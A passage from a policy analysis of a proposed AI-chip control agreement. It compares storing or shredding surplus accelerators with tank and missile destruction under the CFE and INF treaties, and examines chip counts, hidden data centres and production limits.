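Enforcement would also be harder against China or the United States than against Iran. The Security Council could restore sanctions on Iran, and Israel and the United States could bomb it. But China and the United States can each veto new Council resolutions, and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The other parties would have to rely on trade restrictions, sabotage or their own stored accelerators.

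Funding for inspections could also run short. Rauf reports that by late February 2016 the IAEA had spent €15.2 million on its monitoring in Iran, all but €1 million of it from voluntary contributions by 31 states. In November 2020, the funds pledged for JCPOA work were enough to last only until April 2021. A chip inspectorate could avoid such a shortfall by collecting several years' fees from the chips' owners or their governments before the first rack went into storage.

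### A trial with fifty racks

A company and an independent inspectorate could measure fairly cheaply how long stored accelerators would take to restart, which Iran's record cannot show. They could take 50 GB200 racks, leave 10 switched off in their hall, and seal the other 40 in a depot for six months. At $2 an hour per H100e, the owner would lose about $78 million in rent. Older racks would cost less but would be a poorer guide to how newer ones behave.

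Before the racks were sealed, the company would secretly replace some working GPUs with dead ones, without telling the inspectors how many. The share of dead GPUs the inspectors found would show whether the baseline checks worked. Halfway through, the company would cut the depot's data link for a week. The inspectors would then record how many hours they needed to establish that nothing had left.

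At the end, crews would bring the racks back into service as fast as they could, timed from when they broke the first seal. They would record when the first rack could run a job, when all 50 could work together, and how many GPUs had failed. They could then repeat the exercise after removing the hall's coolant pumps and network switches, to see how much time this added. Fifty racks would be too few to test the logistics of moving 5,000, so the parties would still have to estimate how much a larger workforce could speed up the job.

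The result would matter most when compared with the time needed to buy new accelerators. Suppose a party could get replacements in six months. If it could restart its stored chips in two months, destroying them would give its rivals four more months of warning. If stripping the halls raised the restart time to five months, destroying the chips would add only one month of warning, and the party would lose its whole surplus.

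## Can destruction be confirmed? Tanks and missiles under the CFE and INF treaties

Destroying surplus accelerators would give other states extra warning only if they believed the chips were gone. Governments have had to convince each other of this before, with much larger objects. Between 1992 and 1995, the parties to the CFE Treaty got rid of more than 47,000 tanks, guns and other weapons. Between 1988 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Both treaties have since collapsed, but no party is known to have rebuilt a weapon it destroyed under them.

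### Four ways to destroy a tank

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990, Federation of American Scientists' copy) set out how to destroy each kind of weapon. A party had to bring each tank to a declared site as a complete assembly, with its hull, turret and main gun, so it could not claim credit for an empty hull and keep the turret as a spare. The gun had to include its breech, the rear end where the crew loads the shell, and its trunnions, the pivots on which it tilts.

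The owner could then use any of four methods:

| Method | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| Severing | Cut the gun tube within 100 mm of the breech ring, disable the breech, cut off a trunnion, cut two pieces out of the ring that holds the turret, and cut the openings for the final drives (the gears that turn the tracks) out of both sides of the hull |
| Explosion | Fire charges in the gun, turret and hull at the same moment, so that the hull and turret crack and the gun splits |
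| Deformation | Disable the gun in much the same way as for severing, then squeeze the hull and turret until each is at least 20% narrower |
| Smashing | Drop a heavy steel ball until the hull cracks in three places and the turret in one, a trunnion stops working and the gun visibly cracks or bends |

The protocol gave exact measurements for many of these steps. Each piece cut from the turret ring, for example, had to span at least 60 degrees and reach at least 200 mm outwards. An inspector could check this with a tape measure, without judging whether the tank might ever be used in combat again. The parties had made that judgement in advance by agreeing that any of the four methods was sufficient if followed properly. A party needed approval from the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, to use a new method.

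The location of a cut mattered as much as its size. A weapon taken apart at the joints where the factory assembled it can be put back together, so the protocol required cuts away from the joints for rocket launchers and combat aircraft. For tanks, it had a similar effect by specifying what the severed pieces had to contain. A hull that has lost the openings for its final drives cannot take new final drives until someone rebuilds its sides.

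### Spare parts and bulldozers

A party could keep any part that was not on the list. It could pull the engine, radio and sights out of a surplus tank and use them to maintain the tanks it was allowed to keep. This saved money and did little harm to a treaty that limited complete tanks, because a spare engine cannot be used as a weapon.

Parties could also convert some vehicles to civilian use. Each party could convert 5.7% of the maximum tank holdings it had declared at signature or 150 tanks, whichever was more, with a cap of 750. For armoured vehicles, the limit was 15% or 150, whichever was more, with a cap of 3,000. The protocol listed the models that could be converted and 14 permitted uses, including bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and quarry vehicles.

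The owner had to do most of the damage to a tank before converting it, by removing the turret, disabling the gun and cutting away the top of the hull from the front to the middle of the turret ring. The tank then counted as reduced, but the owner had to keep reporting it until the new machine was finished. If the owner abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the tank. Other parties could inspect the finished machines.

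The CFE treaty also let a party write off equipment destroyed by accident, up to 1.5% of its maximum holdings in each category, if it told the others within seven days and sent evidence, such as an investigation report, within 90. The parties accepted this paperwork without requiring the remains, but the 1.5% limit meant that nobody could gain much by reporting false accidents. MIRI's draft would make an owner account for the remains of every burnt or crushed chip.

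### Counting before and after

Any party could send inspectors to watch another party's reductions, and the owner could not refuse them. These visits did not count against the quotas on other inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Inspection* (1990). But the owner could refuse a request to search an area outside the declared sites.

An owner had to announce each batch at least 15 days before starting work, giving the place, dates, types of weapon and methods. A batch lasted between 30 and 90 days. Before the first cut, inspectors could copy the factory serial numbers or put their own marks on the equipment. The owner kept a register at the site of serial numbers and the dates on which work on each item began and ended. The owner had to leave the remains available for at least three days after the batch ended, unless inspectors had already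 finished with them. Inspectors looked for the same numbers or marks on the pieces, and both sides signed a report.

Inspectors had the right to watch the whole process but seldom did. An official American history on the Federation of American Scientists' website describes watching throughout as impractical and an unnecessary expense. A team would usually record the serial numbers, perhaps watch one or two items being destroyed, and go home. The same team or another returned at the end to check the wreckage.

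The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections* describes one such inspection, at a repair plant in Wünsdorf, Germany. Nine inspectors from five countries arrived on 6 August 1992, when 100 armoured vehicles were awaiting destruction. They recorded every serial number, saw two vehicles destroyed and signed their report two days later. They left the other 98 for a closing team, which would work from their list.

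Even these short visits were expensive. At first, Eastern states destroyed small batches over 30 days, so Western teams had to travel often. Many NATO countries declined to lead teams, largely because of the cost. An American colonel suggested smaller teams and larger batches spread over 90 days. Wallner writes that inspections by one country alone cost more and were less efficient than those that several countries planned together. Four Eastern parties never carried out an inspection of their own. A chip agreement with a single international inspectorate would avoid some of these problems.

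### What the CFE parties destroyed

The parties had 40 months, from July 1992 to 16 November 1995, to make their reductions. By Wallner's count, they removed 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured vehicles, 9,349 artillery pieces, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. That came to 47,424 weapons, about 39 a day, or 95% of what the treaty required. Not all of these weapons were scrapped, because the protocol also counted conversions, museum pieces and vehicles used as targets.

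The remaining 5% came to roughly 2,500 weapons. NATO countries had made 90% of their reductions by the end of March 1995, compared with 70% for the Eastern group. That autumn Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine all said, for different reasons, that they could not meet the treaty's terms on time. Belarus had lost eight months to its dispute over the cost of destroying tanks, and a protest by the NATO countries during that time had no effect. Azerbaijan was also well above its limits, and fighting in the region kept inspectors away.

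The sums in dispute were small by military standards. Russia mentioned costs of about 30 million Deutschmarks when it explained why it had not destroyed the equipment moved beyond the Urals. If that covered the 5,500 tanks and armoured vehicles still outstanding there, it came to around 5,500 Deutschmarks each. The other parties eventually allowed some of this equipment to rot outdoors, which was cheaper but left inspectors with no clear point at which a tank had become useless.

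Some parties also reduced the number of weapons they had to destroy by declaring equipment to be for export, which the treaty's counting rules allowed. Russia went further and listed several hundred weapons as awaiting removal from the treaty area, a category that didn't exist in the treaty. Parties to a chip agreement would make similar claims about racks that were "in transit" or "awaiting repair", so the drafters should rule out such categories before the baseline declaration.

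Wallner reports that, apart from isolated cases and the inaccessible parts of the Caucasus, 2,351 inspections turned up no serious difficulties or signs of violations. The problems that did arise were often over access to working bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* records seven formal disagreements by American teams in Belarus, Ukraine and the Czech Republic during the three reduction years, all about which parts of a base the inspectors could enter.

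This is good evidence that states can check on destruction, but weaker evidence that the damage would defeat a determined attempt at repair. Most parties had more tanks than they wanted after the Cold War, and any party that wanted more had easier ways to get them than repairing hulls with their sides cut out.

### How to destroy a missile

The INF Treaty had similar rules for missiles, their launchers and their support equipment. The table gives some examples from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987).

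| Item | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| Pershing II missile (US) | Burn or blow up the rocket stages and crush the front section |
| BGM-109G cruise missile (US) | Cut the body in two lengthwise, cut off the wings and tail, and crush the front section |
| SS-20 missile (Soviet) | Blow it up in its canister or burn its stages, and crush the front section |
| Pershing II launcher | Cut up the launching mechanism and cut the vehicle in two |
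| SS-20 launcher | Cut up the launching mechanism and cut at least 0.78 m off the vehicle behind the rear axle |

Most of the cuts had to avoid assembly joints, as with aircraft under the CFE Treaty. The SS-20's launch vehicle lost only its launching equipment and its tail, so it could probably still have served as a heavy lorry.

The INF Treaty eliminated missiles but let their owners keep the most dangerous part, the nuclear warhead. Owners could remove the warhead and the guidance parts before a missile reached the elimination site, and they did not have to destroy either. The treaty allowed this because both sides regarded warhead designs as secret and the nuclear material was valuable.

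Inspectors checked the type and number of items just before elimination began, and they could look inside the launch canisters. If the owner chose to burn a rocket stage, an inspector had to keep it in view from the final check until the fire was out. The owner could not attach instruments to the stage, because they would have let it use the burn as a test. The treaty also allowed the owner to eliminate missiles by launching them one at a time, at least six hours apart, but not to collect test data from the launches.

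The Soviet Union used eight elimination sites. It destroyed its first missile, an SS-20, at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia on 22 July 1988, and its last SS-20s there on 12 May 1991. Crews destroyed the final launchers and transport vehicles at Sarny, in Ukraine, on 28 May, three days before the deadline. Another official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website says American inspectors observed every Soviet missile elimination, which took 129 teams over the three years.

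INF inspectors watched far more of the work than CFE inspectors did because they had fewer items to cover and the weapons were nuclear. The destruction methods may have been another reason, because an exploded missile leaves little from which to read a serial number.

In total, the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 289 launchers, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), and the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. Including support equipment, the two sides destroyed 7,771 items, and unlike the CFE parties, they finished on time.

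The INF Treaty's elimination rules still missed some missiles. The Soviet Union had given SS-23s, one of the types covered by the treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and did not list them in its declaration. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that Bulgaria finished destroying its missiles only in 2002, with American funding. The rules worked for every missile that reached an elimination site, but they could do nothing about missiles that were never declared.

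### Thirteen years at the factory gate

Either side could have built replacement missiles, so the treaty also put inspectors outside two factories. Soviet inspectors lived in Magna, Utah, where Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. American inspectors lived in Votkinsk, Russia, where workers had assembled the SS-20. From July 1988 until 31 May 2001, up to 30 inspectors at each plant checked departing vehicles for banned missiles.

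The task at Votkinsk was harder because the factory went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. One of its stages looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to tell the two apart.

Inspectors also returned to other declared sites at short notice. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. Across all types of inspection, the United States carried out 851 and the Soviet side 540. The long follow-up cost money, but it let each side look for banned missiles for ten years after the last declared ones were gone.

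### How the treaties ended

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, now known as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department repeated this finding every year until 2018. Russia denied the accusation, said the missile's range was just under 500 km, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Europe.

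The United States withdrew from the INF treaty in August 2019. Russia announced a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned, but dropped it on 4 August 2025. doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the same date for Russia's withdrawal from the treaty.

The 9M729 shows the limits of what inspectors could see. Their inspection rights had expired 13 years before the American accusation. They would probably have missed the missile even if they had stayed longer at Votkinsk, because it came from a different organisation in Yekaterinburg. The case is not evidence of how well the parties destroyed their old missiles, since the 9M729 was a new one.

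The CFE Treaty ended more gradually. Russia stopped taking part in 2007, gave formal notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November, according to *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. Other parties then suspended the treaty, including France in December 2023, Belgium and Canada in February 2024 and Germany in April. Belarus had already suspended it towards Poland and the Czech Republic. On 24 May 2024, its president signed a law suspending it altogether, according to the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement in connection with the suspension of the Treaty* (2024).

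Belgium, France and Germany explained their decisions by pointing to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its withdrawal from the treaty, which left them with obligations Russia no longer shared. None of them complained that anyone had faked the destruction of a tank. The failures of destruction under the CFE Treaty were the missed deadline and the later acceptance of rotting as a method of destruction. Both came from a lack of money, which a chip agreement could address by setting up a fund before work starts.

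Destruction also kept its effect after political support for the treaties ended. When Russia wanted more tanks after 2022, it could take old ones from its depots, but it had to replace any it had cut up in the 1990s.

### Rules that would work for chips

The most useful feature of both protocols is that inspectors can measure the damage, and a chip agreement could copy it. The annex that MIRI's draft leaves unwritten could require chips to be broken into pieces that fall through a mesh with 15 mm holes, about half the width of an H100 die. Inspectors would need only a sieve and a ruler to check the pieces. The annex should also state that a chip destroyed this way counts as gone, so that no party could later reopen the question for political reasons.

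The rule about assembly joints applies directly to accelerators. Their solder joints are assembly joints, so the damage has to go through the silicon.

Requiring complete items would help too. An owner should have to present each rack with all 72 GPUs, and each GPU with its logic die and memory. If any of these parts were missing, the owner would have to show where they had gone before receiving credit for the rack. The annex should list the parts that must be destroyed and let the owner keep the rest, such as frames, cables and power supplies.

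Governments would probably accept inspections they could not refuse more easily at a shredder than at a working data centre, because the owner wants credit for what it has destroyed and an inspector looking at fragments learns little about its business. The CFE parties similarly allowed free access to reductions but let each other refuse searches elsewhere.

The INF ban on collecting test data also has a counterpart for accelerators. An owner with 900,000 H100e due for destruction would have a strong incentive to run them at full capacity until the last day, perhaps on the largest training run it could manage. The parties could prevent this by cutting power to all the surplus racks before any were shredded.

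The INF protocol also required the owner to demolish the shelters and fixed structures for its missiles, and to leave the broken foundations visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited. If a facility cap also required owners to remove spare cooling units and transformers, the same rule would let other states check the removal by satellite.

### Where a chip differs from a tank

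A surplus of 360,000 GPUs from one campus is more than seven times the number of weapons that 30 states removed under the CFE Treaty. If the GPUs were H100s, the surplus would be 19 times the CFE total. Counted by rack, it is 5,000, about a tenth of the CFE total. But racks are harder to inspect than tanks, because an inspector can see whether a tank has its gun but cannot see from outside whether a rack holds 72 working GPUs.

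The method used at Wünsdorf would also fail with a shredder. Inspectors there could record numbers, leave for a month and find the same numbers on the wreckage, but shredding destroys the number along with the chip. If inspectors left after watching two racks being shredded, the owner could shred anything it liked and keep the remaining chips.

Inspectors could get round this in two ways. They could watch every chip go into the shredder, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles, which might take only a few months because a shredder works quickly. Or the owner could first break each package in a press that leaves its label readable, and inspectors would compare the labels with their list and then watch the shredding. A label is easy to move to another chip, so inspectors should first add their own mark, such as a spot of clear resin full of glitter. They could photograph its random pattern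 before and after pressing, much as they photograph the cut fibres in a COBRA seal.

GPUs are also easier to steal than tanks or missiles because they are smaller. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a GPU fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a destruction site would have to search people as well as lorries at every exit.

CFE inspectors did not need to check whether a tank's engine ran, because a broken tank still counted towards the limit. They also had little reason to worry about dummies, since a convincing fake of a 40-tonne tank would be nearly as hard to make as a real one, whereas a fake GPU is comparatively cheap.

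A chip agreement should not copy the INF Treaty's treatment of warheads, which could be removed before the missiles were destroyed. The equivalent would be letting owners remove the fast memory before shredding the logic dies. A memory stack cannot train a model on its own, just as a warhead cannot fly without a missile, but an owner might be able to fit the memory to a new accelerator.

Civil conversion would not work well for accelerators either. A tank without its gun and armour can still push earth, but an accelerator has no obvious equivalent of the gun. An engineer could perhaps disable the links that join GPUs together and leave each one able to run small jobs alone. But a workshop could repair a break on the circuit board, and inspectors could not see one inside the chip. A quota of 5.7%, the limit for tanks, would also exempt about 51,000 H100e from the example campus, equal to half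 the computing power the campus was allowed to keep.

Governments owned the tanks and missiles and could order their own soldiers to cut them up, but AI companies own most of the large campuses and would want compensation. A lawsuit could delay the work past an agreed deadline when the other side had already destroyed its chips. The inspections at Magna showed that a private company's plant can have foreign inspectors at its gate for 13 years, but Hercules only had to accept inspectors, whereas the owner of a campus would lose most of its hardware.

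### Paying people to repair the wreckage

The parties to the CFE and INF treaties understood tanks and missiles well enough to agree on what would make them permanently unusable. Nobody has published an agreed standard for destroying accelerators, but the United States and China could develop one by destroying some and inviting experts to try to get them working again.

They could start with 400 working H100s, which would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, or less if the companies donated older ones. Technicians would test every chip first, so that nobody could blame a failed repair on a chip that had never worked. They would then cut 100 off their circuit boards without touching the silicon, punch one hole through each of another 100, break each die in the next 100 into about four pieces, and shred the rest until everything passed through the 15 mm mesh.

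The organisers would then give a share of each group to a commercial repair shop, a company that packages chips, and a government laboratory in each country. The teams would have six months to work on them. They would earn a large reward for every accelerator that ran a set calculation again, and a smaller one for each memory stack that they could use in another device. They would also have to record their hours and the equipment they used, because a repair that costs ten times as much as a new chip matters only to a state that cannot buy new ones.

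If no team revived any of the 100 shredded chips, statistics alone would show only that the true success rate was probably below 3%, which would still allow nearly 11,000 repairs among 360,000 GPUs. The physical reason for the failures would be stronger evidence. If every team found that it could not reconnect the broken wiring inside a die, testing more chips would add little. If a team revived even one chip, the parties would need to know how, and whether it could repeat the repair on thousands of chips.

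The results would settle much of the annex. If the teams recovered chips with a single hole but none with broken dies, punching would be acceptable only as a step before shredding. If they could reuse the memory stacks for less than the price of new ones, the stacks would have to go on the list of parts to destroy. If breaking a die into four pieces worked as well as shredding it, the parties could choose the press, which would leave a serial number for inspectors to read.

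## Do removals matter if chips are uncounted or replaced?

Removing chips lowers a country's computing power only if its baseline declaration covers nearly all of its chips and new production does not replace the ones removed. Inspectors cannot verify either condition by watching chips being destroyed. Both conditions are harder to meet for accelerators than they were for tanks, because outsiders can count chips only roughly and the world's stock more than doubles every year.

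### How many accelerators there are

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. The unit is almost certainly H100e rather than physical chips, since Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) uses the same total for computing power.

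Chips are harder to find than their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in identified facilities at 15%, but that figure is old and matches Epoch AI's coverage when it launched its site database. At that time, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Cottier put the share at 26% at the end of March 2026. By September Epoch AI had reached 44%, across 86 sites, and its 99 sites now cover about 46%. Many of the chips that seemed missing were probably in places nobody had checked.

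The total is also out of date. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the power of Epoch AI's 99 sites implies a world stock of about 34 million H100e. Epoch AI puts its coverage at 30% to 79%, so the stock could be anywhere from 20 million to 52 million.

Counts of chips sold are better than this, but how much better depends on the maker. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Nvidia discloses the most, and the range for its H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the same quarter, the range is 6,250 to 25,000, which Epoch AI cautions against taking too literally. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by Bloomberg and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 50%.

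Smuggling adds to the problem because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. That is under 0.5% of the world total but nearly 9% of the amount attributed to China, and it would almost fill a site under the 100 MW cap.

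Even an honest owner would struggle to declare every chip on a given day. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the finished servers can then take weeks or months to install. If the time from delivery to installation is two months and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 15% of all the chips ever delivered are still on their way. Inspectors who counted only the chips in working data centres would miss these, so the baseline declaration has to include chips at assemblers, in warehouses and on lorries.

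Some supporters of destroying chips guess that intelligence agencies could count a rival's chips to within 5%. They expect ordinary sales records to exist because nobody has had much reason to hide chips so far. A critic doubts that the agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might reasonably distrust American companies' production records, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones, especially if they had to agree quickly.

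The guess looks reasonable for American chips and optimistic for Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An auditor with access to those companies' purchase records could count most of the American chips. Outsiders lack detailed sales figures for Huawei and disagree about how much it produced last year.

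### What an undercount does

Suppose a party hides a share *h* of its chips and removes a share *d* of those it declares. Its remaining stock, as a fraction of what it really had, is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) + *h* = (1 − *d*) + *hd*

The parties intended to leave 1 − *d*, so the excess, in proportion to that, is *hd* / (1 − *d*).

| Share hidden | Excess after removing half | Excess after removing nine tenths |
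|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 33% | 33% | 300% |

The same number of hidden chips matters far more after a deep cut because fewer declared chips remain. If two countries each have 10 million H100e and agree to destroy 90%, a country that complies keeps 1 million, while one that hides 5% of its chips and destroys 90% of the rest keeps 1.45 million. If they had agreed to destroy half, the totals would be 5 million and 5.25 million, an advantage hardly worth the risk of being caught.

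The bottom row is plausible. If the higher estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is one and a half times the lower, and inspectors accept the lower when the higher is right, they will miss a third of that year's Huawei chips. The error in the count of China's whole stock would probably be smaller, because China also owns Nvidia chips and older Huawei ones.

A small error in the world total can hide a large error in one country's. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e that have no known company as owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of their total. But if all of it were in China, on top of the 1.12 million already attributed there, nearly half of China's stock would be uncounted. This case is extreme, but it shows why the parties would need an error limit for each country. A million H100e would also be a lot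 of computing power in one place, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million in total.

An overcount could lead a government to accuse an honest rival of hiding chips that no longer exist. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, and a government that counted the same way could make this mistake. The rival could not prove it had scrapped the chips, because nobody was issuing destruction certificates at the time. The parties could agree on an allowance for old scrap, but a generous one would also let a cheating party hide working chips.

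### Which undeclared sites can be found

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 MW, which hold around 10,000 H100e. The computers at such a site could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but they need cooling towers or large chillers, which usually stand beside much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

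At 1,000 H100e, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 H100e, the data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also ambiguous. Computers draw a steady load day and night, which is unusual for an office, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

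The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes largely from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. None of those sites was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a state that tried hard might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public classifier, because they have informants and intercepted messages as well as images.

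A cap on known gigawatt campuses avoids most of these difficulties. Inspectors can work out the surplus at Colossus 2 by counting the racks there, and the result doesn't depend on whether the world has 20 million or 52 million H100e. A hidden 5 MW site would not break a 100 MW cap, and any site big enough to break it is at least ten times the size at which satellites can reliably detect sites.

If the parties wanted to halve the world's stock instead, that 5 MW site and thousands like it would matter. Epoch AI has yet to locate about 54% of the world's AI computing power, and its figures do not show how much of that is in buildings too small for satellites to identify. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They also say that many small sites could train a model together, so an agency that found only the large ones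 might miss most of the operation.

### How quickly new chips fill the gap

A perfect count would still leave the problem of replacement. Suppose the world's stock would otherwise grow by a factor *G* every year, and the parties remove a share *d* of it once. If factories carry on as before, the stock after *t* years is *G*ᵗ − *d* times what it was before the cut. It is back to its old level when *G*ᵗ = 1 + *d*, so

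*t* = ln(1 + *d*) / ln(*G*)

With threefold annual growth, half the stock comes back in about 4.4 months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, but growth seems to have slowed a little since. *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity for the latest year. It also puts growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, so either figure can be used for *G*.

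| Measure of growth | *G* | Months to replace half | Months to replace nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity, yearly average since 2022 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| Threefold illustration | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The last row uses another Epoch AI measure, the amount of work the world's chips can do when running AI agents. That capacity grew much faster than the number of H100e, so counting in H100e may understate how fast chips are replaced.

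A 100 MW facility cap would remove much less than half of the world's AI computing stock. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, it would remove at least 5.8 GW out of 15.7 GW. That is about 17% of the world's stock, if no other sites exceed the cap and power is a fair guide to computing. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, factories would replace that share in two months, even if inspectors shredded every removed chip. They would replace the 900,000 H100e from the example campus in about ten days. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, so it alone could replace the campus's surplus in about six weeks.

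The cut still has some effect after the stock returns to its old level, because without it there would be even more chips by then. But the delay shrinks quickly. If the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, removing half of it initially sets the world back by 8.7 months. The delay falls to 2.7 months after one year and to one month after two.

These figures assume that owners retire no chips and governments put no limit on production. Retirement makes little difference while growth is this fast, since chips more than five years old would make up under 1% of the stock. The assumption about production matters more. Factories probably could not speed up much to replace the chips the parties had destroyed, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, as Epoch AI notes. They might well slow down, because a company would be reluctant to order more hardware if inspectors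 had just destroyed $23 billion of what it owned.

The cap would also keep replacements out of the old campus, so new chips would have to go to sites below 100 MW. It would have a larger effect on planned campuses, such as Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. At 100,000 H100e a site, Meta would need 37 sites for the same chips. A facility cap can therefore change where computing power is located for years, but it has little lasting effect on the total.

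### Limits on production

To make a cut in the total last, the parties would have to strictly limit new chips. At 2.6-fold growth, factories are adding chips at a yearly rate equal to 96% of the existing stock. The table shows how long factories would take to replace the removed chips under different limits, still ignoring retirement.

| Production after the cut | Time to replace half | Time to replace nine tenths |
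|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 5.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Frozen at today's rate | 6.3 months | 11.3 months |
| Half of today's rate | 12.6 months | 22.6 months |
| A tenth of today's rate | 5.2 years | 9.4 years |

A freeze would make a cut of half last only about five weeks longer. It would take something close to a halt to make the cut last for years.

The limit should apply to computing power, because makers could get around a limit on the number of chips by making better ones. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled.

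Chip production is easier to monitor than small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the regime they describe, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers outside the regime, and production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complicated.

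They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part. Huawei relies heavily on Chinese manufacturers, so China would have to let foreign inspectors into factories it built partly to escape American control. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted inspectors at one factory, but those inspectors checked only what left the plant. At a chip factory, inspectors would need to know how many wafers went in and how many good chips came out, figures that manufacturers guard closely.

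Production limits cannot replace removals. If all production stopped tomorrow and chips lasted five years, 85% of today's stock would still be working three years later, because most of it is new. A state that feared a dangerous model in the next year or two would get almost nothing from a production limit alone. It would need a removal to lower the stock and a production limit to keep it down.

### What the errors do to each course

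Redistribution is the option least affected by a bad count, because it does not try to reduce the total number of chips. A chip missing from the baseline matters mainly if its owner secretly installs it at a receiving site and pushes that site over the cap, which inspectors could discover by counting the racks there. New production is a bigger problem, because new chips would compete with relocated ones for the same small sites with spare power, and the owner would probably give the space to the new ones.

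Storage lets governments correct an undercount later. If inspectors find 500,000 hidden H100e in the third year, the cheating party can put them into the depot, or the honest party can take an equal amount out. A production limit would keep stored chips useful for longer, so parties that adopted one would need to guard the depot more closely.

Destruction requires the most accurate count, completed before any chips are shredded. An honest party that has destroyed 90% of its chips cannot get them back when it learns that its rival hid 5%. Destroying chips in small rounds would limit the damage only if the hidden chips were discovered between rounds. Destruction also depends more on production limits than storage does, because shredding chips that a rival can soon replace costs money and adds little security.

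Parties that want deep cuts could first store the surplus chips while inspectors improve the count and set up monitoring at the factories, then shred the chips once the count and the monitoring have been reliable for a year or two. A state that expects the agreement to collapse sooner would reject this plan, because its rival could take the chips back out of storage before they were shredded.

### Testing the five per cent

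Governments could test how accurately their agencies count chips in the other country without waiting for a treaty. Each agency would give a neutral auditor a sealed list estimating how many chips every large owner there holds. The auditor would pick a few owners at random and compare their purchase records and serial numbers with the estimates. Because the choice would be random, a government could not know which owners' records to alter beforehand.

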